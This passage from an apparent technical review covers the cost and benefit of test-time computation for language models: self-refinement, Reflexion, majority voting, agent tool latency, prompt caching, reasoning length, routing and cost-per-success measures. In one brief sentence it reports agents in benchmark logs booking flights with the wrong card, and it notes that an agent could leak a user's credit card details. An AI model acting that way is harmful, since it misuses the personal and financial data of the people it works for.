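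With R rounds, the method makes 1 + 2R calls, which must run one after another. In the earlier Llama 3 70B example, a single user would wait about 25 seconds for seven successive outputs of 500 tokens, not counting the extra time to process the longer prompts. Seven parallel samples would take less than 4 seconds.

Revision helped most on tasks where a critique could point to something specific. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, revision raised GPT-4's score from 15% to 45%. On grade-school mathematics, three models gained between 0 and 0.2 percentage points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source flagged wrong answers. Early revisions brought most of the benefit. On a code optimisation task, the first revision raised the average score from 22.0 to 27.0,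 and the next two added 1.8 in total.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model starts again after a failed attempt instead of editing its answer. It first writes a short note about the mistake, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The software usually keeps only the last one to three notes to limit the prompt's length. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks within 12 trials. A simple rule triggered a note whenever the agent repeated itself or took more than 30 actions.

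On HotpotQA, however, the software compared each answer with the correct one and allowed retries only on questions the agent had got wrong. A system answering a new question has no correct answer to check against, so the model has to find its own mistakes, and reflecting on an answer that was already right can do harm.

### Revision and voting at equal cost

Three rounds of Self-Refine use seven model calls, so beating a single answer doesn't show that criticism was a good use of the extra computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods with a majority vote using the same number of generated tokens. The methods included Self-Refine, Reflexion, debate between copies of a model, and asking the model to pick the best of eight of its own samples.

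Mirzaei tested three Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, without giving any method the correct answers. Mirzaei estimated voting accuracy at each token budget from 16 samples per question. In 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat voting. Methods did reliably worse than voting in 10 comparisons, and the other 26 showed no clear difference. Two of the 10 worse results remained significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

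| Model and test | One chain of thought | Self-Refine | Vote with as many tokens as Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
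| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought while using about five to six times as many tokens. The most likely explanation is that the critiques rarely changed an answer, which would fit the feedback that Madaan and colleagues saw.

Reflexion had a similar problem. The smallest model marked its first answer correct on every question, so it never retried, and the method used little more compute than one chain of thought. Mirzaei therefore also tested a version that always made three retries, which scored 4 to 10 points below a vote that used the same compute.

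Asking the model to choose among its own samples was also worse than taking the most common answer. With the same eight samples, the model's choice scored 5 to 17 points lower for the two smaller models. For the largest, it scored only 1 to 2 points lower, which could have been chance.

The MATH-500 figures probably overstate the advantage of voting. A limit of 1,024 tokens per output cut off some long solutions, which can leave a method that produces one answer with none, while a vote loses only one of its samples. On the 109 questions that every method finished with the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine trailed the vote by 4.5 points instead of 6.3, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. No solutions were cut off on GSM8K, where Self-Refine also lost to the vote with all three models.

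Other design choices favoured revision. Mirzaei counted only the tokens the model wrote, but customers also pay for the drafts and critiques the model rereads. Mirzaei also left waiting time out of the comparison.

All three models are small, so the results are weak evidence of whether a frontier model can usefully criticise its own work. They also don't apply to essays or summaries, where a system can't choose an output by counting identical answers. In Yao and colleagues' writing test, up to five revisions raised the average coherence score of GPT-4's passages from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the 7.56 for a tree search. GPT-4 gave the scores itself, though people also preferred the tree search's passages to those from a single chain of thought.

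### Agents and tool calls

An agent alternates between calling a model and using a tool, such as a search engine, a web browser or a program that runs code. In the common ReAct design, the model reasons briefly, chooses an action, reads the result and repeats. A plan-and-execute agent first writes a list of steps, then carries them out with tools. It uses a further model call to decide whether the evidence is sufficient or the plan needs to change.

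*Timely Machine* (2026) gives an agent's total time as the time it spends generating text plus the time it spends waiting for tools, summed over all its steps. For example, an agent that makes 20 model calls of 3 seconds each, and waits 1.2 seconds for a tool after each one, takes 84 seconds. A faster model can't reduce the 24 seconds spent waiting for tools.

In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) measured these waits for several agent designs built on Llama 3.1 models. On average, tools took 30% of the total time and the model 69%. A local copy of a shopping website responded in about 20 milliseconds, but each request to Wikipedia took 1.2 seconds. On some tasks the GPU was idle for up to 54.5% of the time. Using those gaps to work on other requests raised the number of HotpotQA questions a server could handle per second 25-fold. Overlapping the steps of a single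 request is harder, because the model has to read one tool's result before it can choose the next action. An agent called LLMCompiler starts some tool calls while it is still writing its plan, but the two overlapped for only 18% of the total time.

### The cost of rereading history

At every turn, an agent usually sends the model its instructions and everything that has happened so far. If each turn adds g tokens, the model reads g tokens on the first turn, 2g on the second and so on. Over T turns, the total is

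g·T(T + 1)/2.

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens on each of 50 turns therefore processes 2.55 million input tokens, even though its final history is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of turns would multiply the input tokens by about four. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that input makes up the vast majority of web agents' tokens.

With prefix caching, the server processes each of the 100,000 tokens once and reuses the stored keys and values. For Llama 3 70B on the eight H100s from the earlier example, this cuts the minimum prefill time over the 50 turns from about 104 seconds to about 5. Decoding still slows down as the cache grows to about 33 gigabytes by the last turn.

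Providers pass on part of this saving through lower prices. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), cached input can cost about a tenth of the normal price. In the 50-turn example, 100,000 tokens are billed at full price and 2.45 million at a tenth of that price. The total is the same as for 345,000 tokens at full price, a saving of 86%. This leaves out any fee for storing the cache.

The savings from caching vary in practice. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) ran long agent tasks with no caching and with the best caching set-up for each model. Caching cut the cost by 78.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45.9% for GPT-4o, and the time to first token by 22.9% and 30.9% respectively. Earlier calls had already filled the cache when those tests began, so a service with infrequent requests might save less.

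Removing old material also shortens the prompt, but it can interfere with caching, which requires the new prompt to begin with the same tokens as the stored one. Suppose the agent in the example keeps only its last ten turns. It then reads 910,000 tokens instead of 2.55 million. But once the history is full, each step removes the oldest turn and changes the beginning of the history, so the server can't reuse it and everything the agent reads is charged at full price. In total, its input costs as much as about 829,000 ordinary tokens, 2.4 times the cost of keeping the entire history in the cache.

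Trimming in large blocks avoids most of this problem. If the agent replaces its first 25 turns with a 2,000-token summary and then continues as before, the input costs as much as about 232,000 ordinary tokens, a third less than with caching alone. However, the summary may omit a detail the agent needs later.

Caching also helps a server handle more users. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it cut the time agents spent waiting for the model by an average of only 15.7%, because most of that time went on decoding. But on a busy server, it raised the number of ReAct requests handled per second 5.6-fold, compared with a 3% increase for ordinary chats, because without caching, each agent's long prompts repeatedly delayed other users' answers. Caching also saves memory in tree search, where branches share the same beginning. It reduced the memory LATS needed for keys and values by 64.8%.

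### What agents gain for the extra time

*When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (Ghoshal and Al-Bustami, 2026) compared a single model call with a plan-and-execute agent on two tasks. Event-QA asks factual questions about events, and the agent could search Wikipedia or query DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. In the other task, the model replied to posts from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the agent could search the web. For Event-QA, the table gives the best tool for each model.

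| Task and model | One call | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event-QA, GPT-4o | 47.5% in 8 seconds | 67.5% in 317 seconds, with DBpedia |
| Event-QA, GPT-4o-mini | 35% in 7 seconds | 55% in 84 seconds, with Wikipedia |
| ChangeMyView, GPT-4o | 70% in 6 seconds | 40% in 21 to 27 seconds |
| ChangeMyView, GPT-4o-mini | 75% in 6 seconds | 50% in 150 to 216 seconds |

Looking up facts helped with factual questions, although GPT-4o took 40 times as long when it did so. GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia scored higher than GPT-4o without tools, and its tokens cost about a seventeenth as much. But each score is based on 40 questions, so a gain of 20 points amounts to eight questions. The researchers had also used half of the 40 to tune the agents.

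The ChangeMyView scores are weaker evidence. A reply counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reply written by a person, so an agent that found a new and persuasive argument could score badly. Planning and search made replies less similar to the human ones, but this may have little to do with how persuasive they were.

Kim and colleagues also measured the GPU energy used by the most accurate versions of Reflexion and LATS on HotpotQA. They compared them with ordinary chat replies from the same models:

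| Model and method | Accuracy | Time per request | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, chat reply | not applicable | 4.2 seconds | 0.32 watt-hours |
| 8 billion parameters, Reflexion | 38% | 649 seconds | 41.5 watt-hours |
| 8 billion parameters, LATS | 80% | 381 seconds | 22.8 watt-hours |
| 70 billion parameters, chat reply | not applicable | 6.4 seconds | 2.55 watt-hours |
| 70 billion parameters, Reflexion | 67% | 720 seconds | 348 watt-hours |
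| 70 billion parameters, LATS | 82% | 306 seconds | 158 watt-hours |

The agents used 62 to 137 times as much energy as the chat replies, but the tasks differed, since only the agents were answering HotpotQA questions. The machines also handled one request at a time, so the energy mostly reflects how long each request occupied the GPUs, including time spent waiting for responses from Wikipedia.

Simpler agents use much less of a shared server's capacity. One GPU running the smaller model could handle at most 6.4 chats per second, 2.6 ReAct requests on HotpotQA, or 1.2 on the shopping site, so a ReAct request takes about 2.5 to 5 times the capacity of a chat. LATS, which made an average of 71 model calls per request, would take far more.

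The small model with LATS did better than the large model with Reflexion and used a fifteenth of the energy. It scored 80%, compared with 82% for the large model with LATS, a difference of one question out of 50. These accuracies may be higher than a real user could expect, because the original versions of both methods used the true HotpotQA answers for feedback, and Kim and colleagues generally started from the official code.

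Extra rounds of Reflexion soon brought little improvement for the added time. Raising the average time from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds increased accuracy by 4 percentage points, but a later gain of the same size took another 269.5 seconds. By contrast, widening the LATS search from one sampled child per state to 16 raised accuracy by 14.4 points and cut the average wait by 196 seconds, because the search found good answers in fewer sequential steps. The wider search needs more memory and makes more calls at once, so it suits a server with spare capacity.

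### When search is worth the cost

Search saves the most computation when a problem has many uncertain steps and a reliable check can catch mistakes early. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, so a system that checks only finished answers writes about 10,000 steps for each success. A system with a perfect check on every step can retry each step until it passes, and writes an average of 20 steps in total.

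An imperfect check can still be useful. If it accepts every right step and 20% of wrong ones, 83% of the accepted steps are right, and all ten are right 16% of the time. With a reliable test of the final answer as well, the system needs about 100 proposed steps per success. But if the model gets each step right 95% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds 60% of the time without any checks, and checking every step may take more compute than it saves. This helps explain why tree search was so much more useful on the Game of 24 than on grade-school mathematics.

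The calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are independent. A model that evaluates its own proposals may accept the same wrong step every time, as the Self-Refine results suggest. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes checks by a program from learned evaluators, whose scores are only a proxy for correctness and depend on how developers trained and used them. A program may also check only part of what matters. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem, so the search still has to estimate which valid steps are promising.

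An agent can also use extra computation only at steps where the right action is uncertain. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* found that sampling several candidate actions at every step improved web agents inefficiently and inconsistently. The paper proposes sampling a few actions and using more computation only when they disagree.

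## Longer reasoning within a single answer

Search and agent systems use outside software to choose what the model does next. A reasoning model makes many of those choices in its own text. Before answering, it writes a long chain of reasoning in which it can check a step or abandon one approach and try another.

### Training a model to reason

In prompted chain of thought, a user asks an ordinary model to work step by step, and the model imitates the worked solutions in its training text. Those solutions usually show only the finished argument, so a prompted model seldom goes back over its work.

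A reasoning model is also trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check. If checking a step or trying a second method produces more right answers, training reinforces those habits and the outputs get longer, even when the reward doesn't depend on length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated 16 outputs per question during this training, and its accuracy and response length rose together, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning.

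OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The charts plotted accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, against computation on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise means that each further gain takes a multiple of the computation. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, reported that o1 made far fewer mistakes when its training examples covered the kind of steps a task needed.

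### What a long chain costs

For an output of n tokens after a prompt of P tokens, decoding takes about

n × (2N + a(P + n/2)) FLOP,

where N is the number of parameters and a is the attention arithmetic per token of context, about 2.6 million FLOP for Llama 3 70B. The first term grows in proportion to the output's length, and the attention term eventually grows with its square. After a 1,000-token prompt, attention makes up 14% of the arithmetic for a 16,000-token output and 24% for a 32,000-token one.

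The table compares one 16,000-token chain with sixteen 1,000-token samples, using the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on eight H100s. The prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the samples share its cache. The busy machine is always generating 100 outputs of the same kind, all at different stages.

| | One 16,000-token chain | Sixteen 1,000-token samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2,760 trillion FLOP | 2,440 trillion FLOP | 1.1 |
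| Wait, idle machine | 116 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 15 |
| Wait, busy machine | 351 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 37 |
| Chip time, busy machine | 28 GPU-seconds | 12 GPU-seconds | 2.3 |

Both methods write 16,000 tokens and need a similar amount of arithmetic. But the long chain takes 16,000 sequential decoding steps, while the samples, generated in parallel, take only 1,000. On the busy machine, the chain also uses more than twice the chip time because its steps read a longer cache. A customer charged a list price per output token would pay the same for either.

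Longer chains also limit how many users a machine can serve at once. A server writing 100 outputs of 32,000 tokens each, all at different stages of completion, would need about 560 gigabytes of cache, plus 140 gigabytes for the weights. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, so the server would have to write fewer outputs at once. Each user would then pay for a larger share of the time spent reading the weights.

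### How much accuracy longer reasoning adds

Many providers let customers choose an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 model at all five settings on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. Its Intelligence Index combines tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work, and many of the tasks need several model calls.

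| Effort | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Time per task | Wait for first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 minutes | 6 seconds |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 minutes | 97 seconds |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 minutes | 200 seconds |

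Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds 9 points and uses 7.9 million more tokens. Going from medium to max adds only 5 points, uses another 36.1 million tokens, and nearly triples the time per task. The model generates 45 to 49 tokens a second at every setting, so the longer waits come from longer outputs. At that speed, it can generate about 9,000 tokens of reasoning in the 200 seconds before its answer begins.

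The cost per task rose less steeply than the number of tokens. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a cost per task of $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at max effort. At max effort, the model generated about 27,000 tokens per task, which cost $1.35 at the list price, so most of the cost came from something else, presumably the input that agents reread at every turn.

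Earlier models show the same diminishing returns. For GPT-5, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that token use varied 23-fold between settings, while the score rose from 44 at minimal effort to 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high. In *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, Dubach estimated that each extra point on the index cost GPT-5.6 Sol users about 2 cents per task between low and medium effort, and about 13 cents between medium and max.

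These averages mix tasks that the model can already solve at low effort, where more reasoning is wasted, with tasks that it solves only at max effort, where more reasoning helps a great deal. Comparing reasoning lengths between models is also misleading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about 78,000 tokens per task to get the same score that GPT-6 Astra reached with 27,000.

### Overthinking

Extra reasoning can also make an answer worse. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it corrects a wrong answer 10% of the time and spoils a right one 2% of the time. One reconsideration would then raise accuracy on hard questions from 30% to 36%, but lower accuracy on easy questions from 95% to 94%. With enough rounds, accuracy on both groups would approach 83%, because at that level the model spoils as many answers as it corrects.

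*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that pushing reasoning models to think for longer could lower their accuracy. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than a single chain that the software kept extending, and about 47% more accurate than a single chain of a fixed length. They were only 10.1% more accurate than the model's normal reasoning, so the two larger figures partly reflect the harm from forcing a model past the point where it would have stopped.

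Models can also overthink without being made to reason longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models long tasks made of many simple steps. Qwen3 32B used more tokens when the task had more turns, even when each turn was simpler.

### One long chain or many short ones

Whether a long chain beats several short ones with the same total number of tokens depends on the problem. A long chain does better in a maze with ten two-way forks where every wrong turn soon reaches a dead end. A short chain that guesses at each fork has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, the same as the unchecked ten-step solutions described earlier. A long chain can back out of each dead end, so it gets through the maze after at most ten wrong turns. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved that long chains can have a similar advantage in graph connectivity, the problem of deciding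 which points in a network are linked. For some kinds of graph, one long chain matched exponentially many short ones, and tests on language models supported the result.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found a similar advantage on its long tasks. Voting among samples from a Gemma 3 model helped only slightly and did much worse than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that parallel sampling soon solves the problems that the model is already likely to solve. Each further problem then often takes exponentially more computation, so further progress has to come from using more computation on individual answers.

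Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reported the most one-sided result. They tested five open models with independent attempts and with successive attempts that built on earlier ones, using the same token allowance for both. Successive attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with successive attempts and 30.0% with independent ones.

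However, part of the gain may come from having enough tokens to finish, since each attempt could use at most 4,096, which may be too few for a contest problem. An independent attempt that runs out of tokens contributes nothing to the vote, whereas a successive attempt can continue the unfinished work. Consistent with this explanation, the average advantage of successive attempts was about 19 percentage points on AIME, but only 4.5 on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond.

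In contrast to Sharma and Chopra, *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) reports that parallel sampling beat sequential reasoning on every benchmark and with both sizes of model. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.3% with 32 parallel samples and 30.0% with sequential reasoning on the same budget, no better than its starting score. The paper suggests that a single chain of reasoning can carry an early error forward. The two results are compatible if the first few thousand tokens are the most valuable. A longer chain helps a model that has not had room to finish, but once it has finished, a fresh attempt may help more.

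Voting among parallel samples can take less time than one longer chain of reasoning, even when it uses more tokens. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on MATH-500 using s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. A longer chain reached about 83% accuracy with roughly 2,500 tokens. Parallel voting needed roughly nine times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, but it generated them 16 times as fast and finished 1.6 times sooner. Going from one sample to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points with almost no extra delay. With 64 samples, accuracy rose only slightly further, and the larger cache began to slow the machine down.

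The best choice also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no training in long reasoning, gained little from longer chains, so parallel samples were better by either measure. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the fastest set-up relied mainly on speculative decoding, which sped up each chain by up to 1.64 times. s1.1-32B reached 82.3% within a minute by combining parallel samples with speculative decoding.

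The tests used small batches, which leave arithmetic capacity free for extra samples. On a busy server, nine times as many tokens would still cost several times as much, even though short samples need less cache. Parallel voting is therefore better for a user who needs a fast answer and has spare hardware, while a provider that wants to serve as many users as possible should prefer a longer chain.

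### Controlling the length

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, in which software directly controls how long a model reasons. To stop the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, and the model gives its best answer so far. To prolong it, the software blocks that marker and can add the word "Wait", which prompts the model to continue. Accuracy rose with the budget, and to some extent kept rising when the software prevented the model from stopping two, four or six times. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) notes that the added word carries no feedback about the answer, so the model has to find any mistake itself.

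A hard limit guarantees a maximum wait, but it can cut off a solution just before the end. Another option is to prompt the model to stay within a token budget or skip the reasoning, though it may not follow the instruction exactly. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) lists both kinds of prompt for devices with tight time limits.

An effort setting does not fix the number of tokens either, and a higher setting does not guarantee more of them. In *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, Willison gave four OpenAI models the same short prompt for a drawing in SVG, an image format written as code. GPT-6 Astra wrote 1,906 tokens at low effort and 12,638 at max, which cost 9.55 and 63.21 cents. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote slightly fewer tokens at high effort than at medium, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote almost the same number at low and medium. Each model produced only one output per setting, so these small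 differences may be due to chance.

When several chains run in parallel, software can also save tokens by comparing the chains as they develop. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) tested this on two small Qwen3 models and got higher accuracy than ordinary voting for the same or fewer tokens. Stopping each chain based only on its own progress did worse than ordinary voting.

Developers can also train a model to be brief, for example by subtracting a small penalty from its reward for each token it generates. If a right answer adds one point and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.01, another 5,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. A higher penalty saves more money but also trains the model to give up sooner on hard questions.

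The GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, write less than their predecessors. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) compared models on the same tasks and found that both GPT-6.2 models reasoned unusually little, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had been typical. micjm infers that OpenAI tuned the models to save money. The token counts fit that explanation, but they would be much the same if OpenAI had found a more efficient way to train the models.

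Shorter outputs did not lower overall quality, but they may have hurt performance on some tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving comes from GPT-6.2 Sol's token price, which is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. But GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a test of questions about software, where it left out key facts more often than GPT-6.1 Sol.

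### Reasoning without writing

Written reasoning uses many tokens on grammar and on repeating what the model has already worked out. In latent reasoning, the model does its intermediate work in internal vectors instead of text. One method, Coconut, takes the vector that the network would normally turn into the next token and feeds it back as the next input. This needs fewer steps than writing the reasoning out, but each step must still wait for the previous one.

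*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) introduces Reasoning in Memory (RiM), a method that removes that wait by adding a fixed series of special tokens after the question. Because these tokens are known in advance, the model can process them all in parallel, as it does a prompt. The numbers the network computes at those positions act as its workspace.

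Training has two stages. In the first, the model has to predict the next written reasoning step from each block of special tokens, so it learns to store useful intermediate results there. In the second, it predicts the final answer after every block. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and the time until the first output token. For written reasoning, it shows the time until the first token of the final answer instead.

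| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 23.9% in 16 milliseconds | 36.2% in 28 milliseconds |
| Coconut | 36.9% in 108 milliseconds | 41.3% in 189 milliseconds |
| RiM | 42.1% in 16 milliseconds | 48.8% in 28 milliseconds |
| Written reasoning | 49.1% in 420 milliseconds | 66.9% in 754 milliseconds |

RiM was as fast as a direct answer and more accurate than Coconut, but less accurate than written reasoning. The gap between RiM and written reasoning was 7 points for the smaller model and 18 for the larger. If the gap kept growing with model size, RiM would lose much more accuracy on a frontier model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The tests also covered only grade-school mathematics.

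Another limit of RiM is that extra memory brought little benefit. After the second stage of training, the smaller model's accuracy stayed near 43% across a wide range of memory sizes. That makes RiM easy to deploy, but users can't improve its answers by using more computation, as they can with longer written reasoning. Aichberger and Hochreiter suggest combining RiM with written reasoning for harder problems.

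Latent reasoning can also use parallel samples. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) timed Coconut with up to 32 samples on one H100. Coconut was faster than the same number of written chains, and its speed advantage grew with the number of samples. Choosing among 32 samples took about a fifth of the total time.

A looped transformer is a related design that passes each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding text. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Thinking Machines had released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer with open weights. The model scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, far below the leading models but among the best for the number of parameters it uses per token.

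### Choosing a model and method for each question

Routing chooses a model, a reasoning method or a token budget for each question, so that easy questions don't get methods that only hard ones need. OpenAI built a router into GPT-5, for example. Routing can save a lot of money when a cheaper model is nearly as good. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol one point behind GPT-6 Astra, at $0.72 per task instead of $3.26.

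If the cheaper model can handle 80% of a company's tasks and the other 20% need the expensive one, perfect routing would bring the average cost at those prices to $1.23 per task, 62% less than sending everything to the expensive model. If the router misclassified a quarter of the easy tasks as hard, the average would rise to $1.74, a saving of 47%. If it misclassified half of them, the saving would be only 31%.

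The router could also send hard tasks to the cheaper model, which would lower the cost but give worse answers. If it did this with a quarter of the hard tasks, 5% of all tasks would fail. Rerunning those failures on the expensive model would bring the average cost to only 1.26 dollars, but someone would first have to notice them, and the user would wait for both attempts.

A system can avoid predicting difficulty by always trying the cheaper model first and passing the tasks it fails to the more expensive one. In this example that costs 1.37 dollars per task, plus the cost of checking the answers. This saves money if the cheaper model fails on fewer than 78% of tasks and the check is cheap, but every hard task takes longer. The method also needs a verifier that can recognise a wrong answer.

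Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, trained a small network called EPIC to choose among combinations of model, search method, voting rule and number of samples. For each training question, they gave every combination a score of

λ × accuracy + (1 − λ) × (1 − cost),

where cost is the number of tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much accuracy matters. The network learned to predict which combination would score best on a new question. On the MATH problems, it matched the accuracy of individual methods with up to 75% fewer tokens.

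EPIC also uses a formula for how quickly a vote becomes reliable. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time, the formula guarantees 95% accuracy with 36 samples. At 55%, the same guarantee takes about 600 samples. A router that adds samples for every hard question would also waste money on questions where the model prefers a wrong answer.

Judging difficulty also takes computation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an earlier method used a quarter of the computation of best-of-N sampling, but needed considerable extra computation to estimate how hard each question was. EPIC chooses quickly once its network is trained, but its training data included 80 solutions per question for each basic set-up. Generating that much data makes sense for a service that receives many similar questions. If the questions change, the router's estimates may become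 less accurate, and the service would have to generate new training data or accept a smaller saving.

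## How to compare cost with answer quality

Choosing a model, method or token budget means weighing accuracy against cost, and two reasonable ways to weigh them can rank the same methods in opposite order. Suppose one method costs 1 cent per attempt and is right 20% of the time, while another costs 10 cents and is right 90% of the time. The first costs less per correct answer if software can recognise a wrong answer and try again, but the second is far better if wrong answers go unnoticed and do harm.

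### Cost per solved task

Cost per solved task is the total spent on a set of tasks, including failed attempts, divided by the number solved. For example, if two methods each try the same 100 tasks once, the cheaper one might cost $1 in total and solve 20, which is 5 cents per solved task. The more expensive one might cost $10 in total and solve 90, which is about 11 cents per solved task. A method that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p independent attempts on average, so these figures are also the average cost of retrying one task until an attempt succeeds, if a free check catches every failure.

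If nobody detects the errors, each task gets only one attempt, and its expected total cost is

cost of the attempt + (1 − p) × cost of an error.

| | 1-cent method | 10-cent method |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 90% |
| Cost per success, with a free check | 5 cents | 11 cents |
| Cost per success, with a 33-cent check | $1.72 | 48 cents |
| Expected total per task, if each undetected error costs $1 | 81 cents | 20 cents |

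The more expensive method has the lower expected total cost whenever an undetected error costs more than about 13 cents. Even if every error is detected, its total is lower when each check costs more than about 1.6 cents, because the cheaper method needs more checks. The 33-cent check in the table represents one minute of work at $20 an hour.

The costs per success are also valid only if retries are independent. If the cheaper method always fails the same 80 tasks, retrying them raises the cost without solving any more.

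Most benchmarks give every failure the same score, however much harm it would do in practice. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, point out that an agent scores zero on a web task whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details. In their logs, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. Some newer tests separate harmful failures from harmless ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one test of office software gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a safety rule, and a test of factual knowledge scores made-up answers separately from accuracy.

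### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculated the cost per success of ten models on six sets of questions. For each problem, they divided the average price of an attempt by the model's success rate. If a human expert would be cheaper, or the model never succeeded, they used the expert's estimated pay instead.

On problems from the 2024 AIME, the average cost was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini, even though each o3-mini attempt cost roughly 100 times as much. An o3-mini attempt still cost only about 2 cents, so most of the $2.03 is pay for a human expert to solve the problems that o3-mini could not. The results therefore depend on wages as well as token prices. When Erol and colleagues used pay rates from India instead, the cheapest models looked slightly better.

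They also found that a majority vote among three or four samples didn't lower the cost per success on any of the six sets. This follows almost entirely from the definition of the measure. A vote among k samples costs k times as much as one sample. The vote can be right only if at least one sample is right, and the chance of that is at most k times the chance for a single sample. Voting therefore can't lower the cost per success on any problem, unless the samples share the cost of the prompt.

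Voting is useful when errors go undetected. Suppose a method costs 1 cent per answer and has an 80% chance of being right on each question, where every question has two possible answers. Taking the majority vote of five independent answers raises accuracy to 94%, but it also raises the cost per correct answer from 1.3 to 5.3 cents. If each undetected error costs $1, voting cuts the expected total cost per question from 21 cents to 11.

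Cost-of-pass can also reward guessing. Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to pick random options on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond. Its cost per success was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real entry, which included the expert's pay. One remedy is to add a penalty for each wrong answer. With a $1 penalty, the guesser's expected total would be about 75 cents per question. They also suggest requiring several successes in a row. A method that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right, while a guesser with four options has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

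### The cost-quality frontier

A buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy can rule out any method that another method beats on both, even without knowing the cost of an error. The remaining methods form the cost-quality frontier.

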